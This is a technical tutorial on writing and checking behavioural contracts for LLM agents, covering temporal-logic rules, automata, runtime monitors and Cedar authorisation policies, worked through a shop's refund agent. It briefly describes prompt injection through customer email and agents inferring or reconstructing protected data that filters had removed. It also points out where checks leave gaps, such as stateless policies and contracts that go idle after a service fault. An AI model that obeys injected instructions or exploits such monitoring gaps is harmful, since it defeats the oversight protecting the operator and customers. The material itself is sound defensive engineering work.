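# Contracts for AI agents: specifying and testing authorisation, verification, progress and containment

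## What a contract on an agent's behaviour is

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text, connected to tools that let it act on other systems. The model reads what has happened so far and proposes a tool call, such as a database query or a payment. The software around the model runs the call and returns the result. This repeats until the model ends the task or a limit stops it. A contract on the agent's behaviour is a condition that a program can check against this sequence of calls and results.

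Contracts matter because some tool calls have effects that cannot be undone. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) locates the danger at the interface between model and tools, because the model's reasoning has external effects only through the calls the model issues. A checker at that interface therefore does not need access to the model's internals.

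### A correct refund in the wrong order

A helpdesk agent for an online shop might read a customer's email, look up the order, issue a refund if one is due, and reply. This example adapts a scenario from *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026), in which a support assistant reads inbound mail, fetches the customer's history, queries a logistics service for the shipping status, drafts a reply and updates tickets. The email is untrusted because anybody can write one, and it may contain instructions meant to hijack the model (a prompt injection). The services behind the tools can also time out or return stale data.

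Suppose a customer writes that order 4471, worth 80 euros, never arrived. One run of the agent might go like this:

| Step | Kind | What happens | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | message | The email arrives and asks for 80 euros back | none |
| 2 | tool call | The agent refunds 80 euros on order 4471; the payment service confirms | 80 euros leave the shop's account |
| 3 | tool call | The agent looks up order 4471; the database returns a price of 80 euros and the carrier's status "lost" | none |
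| 4 | tool call | The agent sends a reply confirming the refund | an email goes out |
| 5 | termination | The agent ends the run | none |

A tester who scores only the outcome will pass this run, because the carrier did lose the parcel, the customer received the 80 euros they were owed, and the reply is accurate. But the agent paid based only on the email and looked up the order afterwards. If the same agent received an email about a parcel that was delivered last week, the same order of steps would pay someone with no claim, and the lookup at step 3 would reveal the loss too late to prevent it. An outcome test would catch this fault only if the test suite included a false claim.

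Each row of the table is a step, which is one recorded event of a run. A step may be a message, a tool call, a memory read or write, a delegation to another agent, or a termination. A run's trace is the ordered record of all its steps, and a prefix is the part recorded so far. A side effect is a change that a step makes outside the agent. Steps 2 and 4 in the table have side effects.

Conventions differ slightly on what counts as a step in the trace. Paduraru and colleagues include user messages, whereas Xiao and colleagues count only the agent's own actions and attach each tool's result to the call that produced it. The difference matters when a contract counts steps, because "within the last three steps" can reach further back under one convention than under the other.

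A predicate is a test that is true or false of a step or a trace. "This step calls the refund tool" is a predicate, and so is "the amount is at most 200 euros". Xiao and colleagues build their contracts from a fixed set of predicates, which test, for example, which tool the agent called, whether an argument matches a pattern, whether the caller holds a permission and how often a tool has run. No language model takes part in the checking, so the same trace always gets the same answer.

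### Step contracts and trace contracts

A step contract is a predicate that a program checks on the record of a single step, for example "no refund exceeds 200 euros". A trace contract is a predicate that a program checks on a whole trace or a prefix of one, for example "every refund follows a lookup of the same order". Paduraru and colleagues write both as functions with two possible values. A step contract is a function *R* → {0, 1}, where *R* is the set of possible step records, and a trace contract is a function *T* → {0, 1}, where *T* is the set of finite traces. The value is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

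The refund at step 2 passes any step contract the shop is likely to write, because the agent is allowed to use the refund tool, the order exists, and 80 euros is under the limit. The refund is wrong because the lookup should have come first. Detecting this takes a trace contract, since the record of the refund would be the same in the correct order, apart from its step number. The verdict (the recorded result of the check) would be that the lookup-first contract failed at step 2. A checker can reach this verdict as soon as the agent proposes the refund, without waiting for the run to end.

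The line between the two kinds depends partly on what the record contains. Step records in Paduraru and colleagues' framework include a filtered copy of the system's state, so an engineer could add a field recording whether the agent has checked order 4471. A step contract on that field would then also catch the early refund.

Whether an agent kept its contracts is a separate question from whether it did its job. Paduraru and colleagues call a run a contract failure if it breaks at least one trace contract, and a task failure if it misses its objective. The refund run is a contract failure and a task success. An agent that looks up the order, sees that the carrier lost the parcel and still tells the customer that no refund is due would keep the lookup-first contract but fail the task. Paduraru and colleagues would report both failure rates. Their formula for contract failures counts only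 breaches of trace contracts, but in their prose they also count breaches of permission limits, which one can check on single steps. A trace contract requiring every step contract to hold would remove this inconsistency. In their survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) prefer a joint measure, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly and with a trace that satisfies the safety property, so the refund run would not count as a success.

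Four conditions cover much of what a tester would want to know about the procedure:

- Authorisation: the agent uses only the tools, parameter ranges and rates in its capability set, the list of what it may do.
- Verification before side effects: a step that checks the relevant condition comes shortly before every step that changes something outside the agent.
- Progress: the amount of work left falls at least once in every stretch of a set length, unless the run ends.
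- Containment: when a fault occurs, the system detects it and responds in time, and the run still ends within its contracts.

Each property can fail while the others hold. The early refund is authorised but unverified. An agent that queries the logistics service forty times and never decides has stayed within its permissions and issued no refund, but it makes no progress. If the logistics service times out and the agent treats the missing answer as "lost", it has done a lookup and will finish promptly, but it will issue a refund because of a fault it didn't detect.

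### Where the idea comes from

The word "contract" comes from software engineering. A program consists of routines that call one another, and when a call fails, either routine can be at fault. In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) proposed writing down what each side owes the other, and used a Paris courier service as his model. The client must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms, with no dimension above 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each party usually gains what the other owes, and the courier has no obligation to deliver a parcel that is too heavy.

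In code, the caller's obligations become preconditions, which must be true when the call starts, and the routine's obligations become postconditions, which must be true when it returns. Meyer gives the example of a routine that attaches a new child to a node in a tree. Its precondition is that the child exists, and its postcondition includes that the node has exactly one more child than before. Class invariants are conditions that bind all the routines working on one kind of object.

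A contract also establishes who is at fault, since a broken precondition is a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. If the refund tool has the precondition that a lookup came first, a refund requested without one is the agent's fault, not the payment service's. Xiao and colleagues divide responsibility in a similar way. Their contracts pair an assumption about the environment (e.g. a policy service supplies valid authorisation data) with a guarantee by the agent (e.g. it issues refunds only within the authorised limit), so a verdict can distinguish a broken environment from a misbehaving agent.

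Some of Meyer's other advice applies less well to agents. He argued against defensive programming, which means checking everything on both sides of a call, because redundant checks add complexity, which leads to bugs. In his view, a routine should not test a condition that its caller must guarantee. He treated run-time checking as optional and secondary to writing correct routines. This makes sense when the caller is code that somebody can read and repair. But nobody can say with confidence what an LLM will call next after it has read a stranger's email, and a payment service that doesn't check the precondition itself will sometimes pay the wrong person. Run-time checking is therefore central for agents.

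Before LLM agents existed, researchers were already using the same contract both to generate tests and to monitor a running system. They did this for web services, which pose a related problem because other programs can access them only through an interface. *Towards Contract-based Testing of Web Services* (Heckel and Lohmann, 2005) applied contracts to testing these services. As Paduraru and colleagues describe it, a contract in that work specifies the admissible inputs and outputs and the protocol of interaction, and they present their own contracts as a generalisation of this idea. *A Model-Driven Approach to Discovery, Testing and Monitoring of Web Services* (Lohmann, Mariani and Heckel, 2007) added the preconditions and effects of each operation to the service description and used them to discover services, derive test cases and monitor execution, with a hotel reservation service as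 the example.

Preconditions and postconditions apply to one call at a time. Methods for judging a whole sequence of calls come from runtime verification. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines this field as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. A program called a monitor reads a finite trace of the run and returns a verdict, either online, while the system runs, or offline, from a recording. Engineers typically generate monitors from a formula in temporal logic, a notation for describing the order of events in time.

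Model checking, an older technique than runtime verification, examines every possible execution of a model of the system. A runtime monitor needs only the execution it observes, so it can be used on a black box, and an LLM is close to that for most of the people who deploy one. A clean verdict therefore covers only the runs that the monitor observed. Leucker and Schallhart wrote that software systems increasingly resemble autonomous agents acting under contracts, and that analysing such systems before they run is "next to impossible", so an important part of verification becomes checking whether each party keeps to what it agreed.

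### A framework that joins the four conditions

Paduraru and colleagues, who published their framework in March 2026, define a contract in terms that include authorisation, verification before action, progress and containment. They aim to make one set of contracts serve several purposes that engineers often treat separately. The framework records each run as a trace with verdicts attached to its steps. It searches for small disturbances to prompts, tools, retrieved documents or memory that cause the agent to break a contract, and it injects ordinary faults such as timeouts and stale data. A mediator between the agent and its tools allows, rewrites or blocks each proposed action. Engineers could then use the lookup-first rule to flag a bad run in testing, to recognise a harmful disturbance during the search, and to block a refund in live use.

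The paper by Paduraru and colleagues contains definitions, metrics and an evaluation protocol, but no experiments. They describe an empirical study as ongoing and name a prototype as the next step. Their work therefore provides no evidence yet that the contracts find faults that other tests miss, or of what resources that takes. For now, evidence has to come from related work with somewhat different contracts. Xiao and colleagues tested theirs on four benchmarks, and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, ran 1,980 sessions with contracts that combine preconditions and invariants with governance rules and recovery procedures.

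The four conditions are not a complete list. Paduraru and colleagues offer them as examples, and their own catalogue of failures includes an agent that carries out a harmful task. An agent can satisfy all four conditions while helping a fraudster, if it uses permitted tools, completes the prescribed checks first and acts without delay.

### Legal contracts, tool schemas and prompts

Beyond the courier example, a contract on an agent's behaviour has little else in common with a legal contract. A legal contract binds parties who agreed to it, and a court can interpret it and award damages. The helpdesk agent has not agreed to anything, and a failed check has only the consequences that engineers attach to it. A legal contract can also use open terms such as "refunds in justified cases", because people can decide later what was justified. A program needs a condition it can compute, such as a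 carrier status of "lost" or a delivery fourteen days overdue, and that condition may be narrower or broader than what the shop meant.

Tools for agents usually come with a schema, which describes a call's arguments and their types. The refund tool might take an order number as text and an amount as a number. Step 2 fits that schema, but so would a refund of 80,000 euros or a refund on another customer's order. Descriptions of web services had the same weakness because they were largely syntactical, and Lohmann and colleagues addressed it by adding what each operation requires and what it brings about. A schema that also caps the amount acts as a simple step contract, but it still covers only one call and cannot express that a lookup came first.

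The shop could also write "always look up the order before issuing a refund" into the agent's prompt. It probably should, since the instruction may make the agent more likely to follow the right order of steps, but it doesn't establish whether the agent did so in a given run. Bhardwaj writes that prompts carry "no formal semantics, no verifiable guarantees, and no enforcement mechanisms". He also calls this gap the root cause of drift and governance failures in deployed agents, but the distinction between prompts and contracts doesn't depend on that much larger claim. The shop can use both, and the sentence in the prompt is a natural starting point for writing the trace contract.

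Bhardwaj also distinguishes contracts from output guardrails, which are filters that inspect each response on its own and keep no memory between turns. Such a filter would pass the reply at step 4, because the email is accurate and polite.

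## How a contract is written and checked against a trace

Checking starts from a log, where agent software usually stores each tool call as a short structured text with the tool's name, arguments and result. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) converts each entry into four items: name, arguments, result and position in the trace. These items show whether a lookup came before a refund, but not which of several agents issued the refund or what evidence it relied on.

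### What a record holds

Paduraru and colleagues record more. Their Message-Action Trace has one record per step, with nine fields. For the early refund on order 4471, the record might look like this:

| Field | Content at step 2 |
|---|---|
| Step number | 2 |
| Acting agent | the helpdesk agent |
| Role | customer support |
| Filtered state | order 4471, ticket open |
| Action | call the refund tool for 80 euros |
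| Observation | the payment service confirms |
| Provenance | the amount derives from the customer's email |
| Step contracts checked | refund tool permitted; amount at most 200 euros |
| Verdict | pass, no violations |

The state field holds only what the checks need, such as identifiers, hashes and redacted parameters, so the log retains less private text. Provenance consists of typed links between items in the trace, such as a link from a tool call to its result or from a claim to the passage that supports it. Here the link exposes the problem with the refund, because it shows that the amount came from a stranger's email and not from the database.

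The type of action determines which step contracts the checker evaluates. A tool call triggers policy checks, a memory write triggers checks on the stored content, and a final reply triggers checks for unsupported claims and personal data. The verdict records whether the step passed, which contracts it broke, how severe the breach was, and how the system responded (e.g. by retrying, escalating or blocking).

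Paduraru and colleagues give "soft" and "hard" as examples of severity levels and let the engineer decide what they mean. A shop might treat an unapproved refund as hard and a reply without an order number as soft. Elkoussy and Perez use four severity levels, each tied to a response, ranging from logging a warning to halting the run.

The record in the table shows no violation because the lookup-first rule is a trace contract. Paduraru and colleagues evaluate trace contracts on every prefix of the trace and again when the run ends. The first violating step is the first step at which any contract fails, and its record identifies the responsible agent. Over many runs, the distribution of these steps indicates whether failures arise early, in planning and delegation, or late, in tool use.

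### Predicates on a single step

ContrAgent, the framework of Xiao and colleagues, has a fixed set of predicates in two families, structural and numeric. Each predicate depends on the session state, the current action and a parameter such as a pattern or a bound.

Structural predicates test for something discrete. Call(refund) is true when the agent calls the refund tool, ArgHas(refund, order, 4471) when the order argument matches 4471, and OutHas(lookup, "lost") when the lookup's result matches "lost". Numeric predicates compare a quantity with a constant. Num(refund, amount) ≤ 200 limits each refund to 200, and Cnt(refund) ≤ 1 allows at most one refund per session. The monitor keeps the running counts itself and updates them at each event.

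The choice of predicate can change what a rule means. If a rule requires only a call to the policy service before a refund, an agent can call it, be refused, pay the refund anyway and still comply. The shop needs a predicate on the policy service's result. Such a predicate cannot be evaluated until the result arrives, so a condition on the payment service's result cannot prevent the payment.

"A lookup of the same order" is harder to express than "a lookup". ContrAgent has a predicate that compares an argument with a stored value, so the monitor could store the order number from the last lookup and compare the refund's order number with it. Elkoussy and Perez instead allow rules of the form "for every x", where x ranges over values extracted from the trace, such as order numbers. Their checker substitutes each value for x and checks each resulting formula separately. If the trace contains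 no such values, the result is a vacuous pass, meaning that the rule holds only because the situation it governs never arose.

### Operators for order and recurrence

Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) combines predicates into statements about a sequence. The older logic LTL assumes that a trace continues forever. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, point out that this assumption fails for business processes, where every case should eventually end. Agent runs should eventually end too. The operators below apply at a given step of the trace, and φ and ψ stand for any conditions.

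| Symbol | Name | True at a step when |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | there is a next step, and φ holds there |
| X_w φ | weak next | the trace ends here, or φ holds at the next step |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds now or at some later step |
| G φ | always | φ holds now and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that |
| φ W ψ | weak until | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds to the end |

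The usual symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) combine these. "Every refund is at most 200 euros" becomes G(refund → amount ≤ 200). ContrAgent can use a language model to draft such formulas from a policy text, for a person to review.

The engineer can also use the "always" operator to include breaches of step contracts in Paduraru and colleagues' count of failed runs, which otherwise omits them. To do this, the engineer lifts a step contract *I* to the trace contract G *I*, which has the value 1 exactly when *I* holds at every step. Because each step contract applies only to certain actions, the lifted version needs a condition in front, such as the "refund →" above. The formula for failed runs ignores severity, so even one minor breach of a lifted soft contract makes the whole run count as failed. The engineer may therefore prefer to lift only the hard contracts.

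### One refund rule as an automaton

Suppose the shop now requires approval from a policy service. Let *refund* be true at a step where the agent calls the refund tool, and *approval* at a step where the policy service answers "approved". "Never refund before approval" is then

¬refund W approval,

which is short for (¬refund U approval) ∨ G ¬refund. The second half matters. With plain "until", an approval must occur at some point, so an agent that correctly turns down a false claim without asking for approval would break the rule. One of Xiao and colleagues' own refund examples has this stricter form.

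To check the rule, a program translates the formula into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). This is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads the trace one step at a time and moves to exactly one next state. Some states are accepting, and a trace satisfies the formula if the automaton finishes in one of them. A standard construction produces such an automaton for every LTLf formula. The approval rule needs three states:

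- *Waiting* is the starting state and is accepting. An approval leads to *Approved*, a refund leads to *Broken*, and any other step leaves the automaton in *Waiting*.
- *Approved* is accepting, and the automaton never leaves it.
- *Broken* is not accepting, and the automaton never leaves it.

At each step, the checker evaluates the predicates, and the automaton then selects its next state based on which are true. The table shows these steps for a compliant run and for the run with the early refund.

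| Step | Compliant run | State after | Early refund | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | email arrives | Waiting | email arrives | Waiting |
| 2 | agent looks up order 4471 | Waiting | agent refunds 80 euros | Broken |
| 3 | policy service approves | Approved | agent looks up order 4471 | Broken |
| 4 | agent refunds 80 euros | Approved | agent confirms by email | Broken |
| 5 | agent confirms by email | Approved | run ends | Broken |
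| 6 | run ends | Approved | | |

The checker does the arithmetic on amounts and counts outside the automaton and passes in only "true" or "false", so three states are enough whatever the amount in euros.

Running the rule by hand also reveals a weakness. Once the automaton reaches *Approved*, the agent can issue fifty refunds on the strength of one approval. If the shop wants one approval per refund, each refund has to send the automaton back to *Waiting*. The formula for this is

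(¬refund W approval) ∧ G(refund → X_w(¬refund W approval)).

The weak "next" allows a refund to be the last step of the run. Both formulas are reasonable readings of "never refund before approval", so the English sentence alone is not enough to tell which one the shop meant.

### Four verdicts on an unfinished run

Evaluating a two-valued contract on every prefix works for the approval rule but gives wrong results for others. One example is the rule that a confirmation email eventually follows each refund, G(refund → F confirmation). In the compliant run, the prefix ending at step 4 contains a refund but no confirmation, so the formula is false there. A checker that logs the first false value would report a violation at step 4, even though the agent sends the email at step 5.

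Runtime verification deals with this by asking about the future as well. After each step, a formula has exactly one of four verdicts:

- Permanently satisfied: the prefix satisfies the formula, and so does every continuation.
- Currently satisfied: the prefix satisfies the formula, but some continuation violates it.
- Currently violated: the prefix violates the formula, but some continuation satisfies it.
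- Permanently violated: the prefix violates the formula, and so does every continuation.

Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces* how to read these verdicts from the automaton. An accepting state is permanently satisfied if the automaton can reach only accepting states from it, and otherwise currently satisfied. A non-accepting state is permanently violated if the automaton can reach no accepting state from it, and otherwise currently violated. For the approval rule, *Waiting* is therefore currently satisfied, *Approved* permanently satisfied and *Broken* permanently violated.

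The confirmation rule needs only two states: *Settled*, which is accepting, and *Owed*, which is not. A refund leads from *Settled* to *Owed*, and a confirmation leads back. Because each state can reach the other, the verdict alternates between currently satisfied and currently violated and is never permanent. In the early-refund run, the approval rule is permanently violated from step 2 onwards, while the confirmation rule is currently violated at steps 2 and 3 and currently satisfied again at step 4.

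De Giacomo and colleagues also write contracts about the verdicts of other contracts. For instance, "if the approval rule becomes permanently violated, the agent must alert a human" creates a duty only after a breach. They express such rules in LDLf, which extends LTLf with regular expressions, and check them with the same kind of automaton.

### What a checker can refute before the end

The approval rule is a safety property, roughly meaning that something bad never happens. More exactly, every trace that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, a beginning whose every continuation also violates the property. For the early refund, the bad prefix is steps 1 and 2, so a checker such as ContrAgent can block the refund while it is still a proposal.

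The confirmation rule is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. However long the agent has delayed the email, it could still send it at the next step, so no prefix of the trace can refute the rule. The checker must wait until the run ends, when a current violation becomes final because the trace can no longer continue. The checker then assigns the violation to the termination step, although the refund that created the duty may have come much earlier, so a useful report would name both steps.

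Winkler and colleagues note that a safety property is never "currently violated", because any violation is permanent. Xiao and colleagues prove a related result for their contracts: if the agent's environment behaved as the contract assumes, a safety guarantee fails on the complete trace if and only if it had already failed on some prefix. A tester can therefore expect live monitoring and later replay to agree on safety rules, but liveness rules need an extra check at the end of the trace.

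Engineers can avoid some of the waiting by adding a deadline. The rule "A confirmation follows within three steps" can be refuted as soon as three steps pass without one, and Elkoussy and Perez classify such bounded rules as enforceable during the run. The deadline has to be realistic, because one that is too short will fail runs that are slow but harmless.

Whoever writes the contract must also decide how to treat runs that end early. With the ordinary "next" operator, an agent that pays and immediately stops has broken the three-step rule, because the trace has no later steps in which it could have sent the email. With the weak version of the operator, the same run complies. The ordinary version seems better for a confirmation, since otherwise the agent could avoid sending the email by stopping.

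### The cost of exact verdicts

The automaton for a refund rule is small, but automata can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. ContrAgent avoids building them in full by keeping a residual formula that the rest of the run must satisfy and rewriting it after each step. For the approval rule, the residual stays ¬refund W approval until an approval makes it "true" or a refund makes it "false". For the confirmation rule, a refund adds F confirmation to the residual and the confirmation email removes it.

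ContrAgent reports a permanent violation when the residual simplifies to "false". These reports are correct but can come late. A residual that requires both F email and G ¬email cannot be satisfied, but simple rewriting may not reduce it to "false". Winkler and colleagues avoid this delay by testing after every step whether the residual is still satisfiable.

They compared their residual method with full automata on 3,637 pairs of formulas and traces from business-process logs, with a limit of 180 seconds per pair. The automata finished 2,621 pairs, the residual method finished 3,535, and running both in parallel finished 3,577. The formulas in this set were large conjunctions of rules mined from the logs, so the residual method's advantage matters less for a team that checks twenty short contracts separately. On a second set of benchmarks, the automata were about twice as fast where both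 methods succeeded.

Arithmetic adds a further difficulty. Suppose a contract says that the total refunded must at some point equal exactly 80 euros, and the agent refunds 100 euros in one payment. The total can only rise, so the contract can no longer be satisfied. An automaton that receives only "total = 80: false" will still report a current violation, because it cannot rule out "true" later. Winkler and colleagues give a similar example. No algorithm can always find the exact verdict once formulas may compare values from one step to the next. Xiao and colleagues restrict themselves to predicates that the checker can compute from the current event and stored counters. This keeps monitoring manageable, but the checker then appears unable to detect when a contract like this one can no longer be satisfied.

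### Four rules that a check of single calls misses

Xiao and colleagues list four rules that depend on the order, history or number of calls, so a guard that checks each call in isolation cannot detect when one is broken. The tool names below are spelled out, and AML stands for anti-money-laundering.

| Rule | Formula | A trace that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only after a policy check | (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund | refund, then check |
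| No changes to the file after the AML check | G(AML check → G ¬modify) | AML check, then modify |
| At most two transfers | G(Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2) | three transfers |
| After reading untrusted content, reconfirm before sending | (¬send U reconfirm) ∨ G ¬send | read untrusted content, then send |

For each rule they built a short violating trace in which every call also occurs in some compliant trace. ContrAgent flagged all four violating traces and none of the compliant controls. The single-call guard missed all four, which the choice of traces guaranteed. These results show what the formulas can express, but not how often agents break such rules.

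The fourth formula does not match its description, because it never mentions the untrusted content. It has the same shape as the refund rule and requires a confirmation before the first send of any run. It would flag an agent that sends an email without having read anything untrusted. It would also pass an agent that obtains a confirmation, then reads a malicious document and sends what the document asks for, which is the attack that the rule is meant to stop. A formula closer to the description is

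G(untrusted read → (¬send W reconfirm)),

under which every untrusted read makes a fresh confirmation necessary. The mismatch may be only a printing error. It does suggest that engineers should test a formula against a few traces by hand, including compliant ones, before they rely on its verdicts.

### Assumptions, guarantees and blame

The LTLf rules so far have all been guarantees by the agent, but ContrAgent also writes the assumption about the environment as an LTLf formula. If *A* is the assumption and *G* is the guarantee (not the "always" operator), a run satisfies the contract if *A* → *G* is true of its trace.

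The split between assumptions and guarantees depends on who controls each predicate. The agent controls which tools it calls, with which arguments and how often. The environment controls tool results, user input, granted permissions and the actions of other agents. Assumptions may use only environment predicates, while guarantees may use both kinds. An assumption is for conditions that should release the agent from all its duties if they are not met. A customer's refund request is outside the agent's control, but it belongs in the guarantee if it triggers a duty during the run.

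During a run, each contract has one of three values:

- IDLE: the assumption is permanently violated, so the agent owes nothing under this contract.
- FAIL: the guarantee is permanently violated, and the assumption is not.
- ACTIVE: neither of these has happened, though a duty may still be pending.

Suppose the contract assumes that the policy service always returns a valid limit, and the agent guarantees that refunds stay within it. If the service returns 100 euros and the agent pays 150, the contract goes to FAIL and the agent is at fault. If the service returns an error message instead of a limit, the contract goes to IDLE and the service is at fault.

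Because the contract is IDLE after the error message, the agent could refund 5,000 euros without violating it. In live use, ContrAgent also intervenes when an assumption fails, which limits the damage, but it cannot intervene in a replay of a recorded trace. The shop can add a second contract with no assumption, such as a 200-euro cap on refunds that applies whatever the policy service does.

Blame can also shift during a run. For example, a contract may assume that the policy service eventually answers every query, and an agent may pay without waiting for the answer. The contract goes to FAIL at the payment. If the run ends without an answer, the assumption has failed too, and under the final value the agent is not to blame for a breach it committed before anyone knew the service was down. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that attribution stays conditional when an assumption depends on future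 events. Assumptions that are safety properties largely avoid this problem because they do not depend on whether something happens later.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) divides responsibility differently. An agent must supply a machine-checkable proof before each tool call. In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. Some clauses must hold at every instant: spending stays within 2,000 euros, the passport goes only to the consulate, and every booked hotel has a rating of at least 7 out of 10. A separate goal requires three booked nights and a granted visa, and the contract ends if the agent has not proved the goal within 30 days. The guarantees rest on assumptions about the proof checker, the software that runs it and the descriptions of what the tools do, but not on any about the agent. The parties record who answers for each assumption, so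 if a clause fails in the real world, they look for the faulty assumption and the person who vouched for it.

### Contracts that contradict each other

As a shop adds contracts, some may become impossible to satisfy together. One contract might use the stricter refund rule, which requires an approval in every run. Another, written by the security team, might forbid this agent from ever calling the approval tool, so every run would break one of them.

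ContrAgent checks for such conflicts before any run. It first checks, for each contract alone, that some environment could meet the assumption and some agent behaviour could satisfy the contract. It then combines all the assumptions and guarantees in the library into one formula and tests whether any trace satisfies it. It adds basic arithmetic facts for this test, such as that a count of at most 5 cannot also be above 7.

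If no trace satisfies the joint formula, the engineer needs to know which contracts are responsible. A minimal unsatisfiable core is a set of formulas that cannot all hold, but becomes satisfiable if any one is removed. In the example, the core contains the two contracts about approval and leaves out the 200-euro cap. *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf formulas* (Roveri, Di Ciccio and colleagues, 2022) introduced four algorithms that extract a core. *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas* (Ielo, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to list all minimal cores, which is useful because repairing one conflict may leave others. ContrAgent uses this second approach and reports a conflict only if the assumptions in the core can hold together, since contracts that never apply at the same time cannot impose conflicting requirements on the agent.

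This test misses conflicts that arise only in some runs. Suppose one contract requires a confirmation email after every refund, and another forbids emails to customers who have opted out. A run without refunds satisfies both, so the joint formula is satisfiable and ContrAgent reports no conflict. But once a customer has opted out and then received a refund, no continuation can satisfy both contracts. An engineer could find this conflict in advance by adding this sequence, F(opt-out ∧ F refund), to the joint formula and checking whether it is still satisfiable.

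Monitoring each rule separately during the run will not reveal the conflict either. After the refund, the email rule is currently violated and the opt-out rule is currently satisfied, and each could still be satisfied when the run ends. Only a monitor that checks both rules together would report a permanent violation. De Giacomo and colleagues let the engineer state in advance which rule takes precedence when two conflict. If the shop gave precedence to the opt-out rule, the missing confirmation email would no longer count against the agent.

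## Authorisation before action

Authorisation concerns whether the agent that proposes an action may take it at all. Let need(*a*) be the capabilities that an action *a* requires, and Cap(*i*) the capability set of agent *i*. Agent *i* may take action *a* only if

need(*a*) ⊆ Cap(*i*).

The rule compares two sets because one action can require several capabilities. Emailing a customer's order history to a courier requires permission to read the history and permission to send data outside the shop, and an agent with only one of these must not do it. Paduraru and colleagues use a simpler version, in which each agent has a set of allowed actions and any action outside the set is a role violation. An agent's drift score for a run is the share of its steps that are role violations, so one forbidden call in twenty steps gives a score of 0.05.

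Under the principle of least privilege, an identity holds only the permissions its task requires. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) traces the principle to the 1970s. The helpdesk agent has no reason to delete customer accounts, so its permission set should not include that right, even if the agent has never tried to use it, because a hijacked agent might.

The check also has to run outside the model. A limit in the prompt works only if the model follows it, and the same model reads the stranger's email, which may contain instructions to ignore the limit.

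### Limits on tools, arguments, data and delegation

An agent usually acts with a credential, such as a key or token that a service accepts as proof of authority. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, give the example of an agent that has to summarise the issues of one engineering project with a credential that can read many projects. The service will accept a request for any of them, although only one belongs to the job. The helpdesk agent could have the same problem at four levels:

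| Level | What the credential might permit | What the job requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | look up, refund, reply, delete a customer | look up, refund, reply |
| Argument | a refund of any amount on any order | at most 200 euros, on the order in the open ticket |
| Data returned | the full customer record | price, carrier status and delivery date |
| Delegation | pass any task to any agent | pass shipping queries to the logistics agent |

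Millstone and colleagues point out that a tool hidden from the model but still callable needs an authorisation check where the call runs. Removing "delete a customer" from the list of tools the model sees is therefore not enough on its own.

The limit on returned data is easy to overlook because reading seems harmless. A clerk who opens a customer record chooses what to copy elsewhere, whereas an agent takes the whole record into its context. A card number may then end up in an email, and a hidden instruction may influence the agent's next call. Millstone and colleagues therefore put a program between the agent and the service. It decides whether a call may proceed and narrows the query. When the response arrives, it drops records outside the job, removes or masks fields, and passes only the result to the model. The data's owner sets the maximum access, which the agent's builder can reduce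 but not raise.

A prototype of the boundary was tested on mock versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow, with four models and 3,621 trials. A trial failed if protected data entered the agent's context, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% with prompts alone to 0.2% with the boundary. The share of tasks the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, but the share completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points.

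Four answers still contained an exact protected value that the agent had reconstructed, though the value had never entered its context. In another trial, an agent drew conclusions from the number of rows that the filter let through. Removing a field keeps its value out of one exchange, but doesn't stop an agent from inferring the value from the remaining data.

### A refund policy in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for authorisation policies from Amazon Web Services (AWS). *AutoCedar* (2026) summarises the form of a rule. It has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that names a principal (who acts), an action and a resource (what the action touches), and optional conditions. For the helpdesk agent, a rule might look like this:

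```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"helpdesk",
    action == Action::"refund",
    resource == Shop::"orders"
)
when { context.input.amount <= 200 };
```

The scope limits which tool the agent can call, and the "when" clause limits the argument. Cedar denies every request that no rule permits, so the shop does not need to list the forbidden tools. If a permit rule and a forbid rule both match, Cedar denies the request. The shop could therefore add a rule that forbids all refunds during a fraud investigation without editing the rule above.

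Even a short rule can differ from what its author meant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but the policy beneath it checks for an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

In AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, a gateway uses Cedar policies to check tool calls before they reach the tools. AWS says it chose Cedar partly because automated reasoning tools can analyse its policies. Engineers can use such an analysis to find rules that conflict or never take effect before any agent runs.

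### Rules that depend on earlier steps

A Cedar decision is stateless, meaning it depends only on the current request and the data supplied with it. It therefore has the same limitation as the single-call guard that Xiao and colleagues tested. Cedar alone cannot express "refund only after approval", because the agent sends the same request with or without approval. It also cannot express "at most two transfers", because a third transfer can be identical to the first.

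The application could keep the history itself and attach a field such as "approved: true" to each request. The rule would then depend on code outside the policy to set that field correctly. In mid-2026, *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* still listed temporal conditions for Cedar policies as future work.

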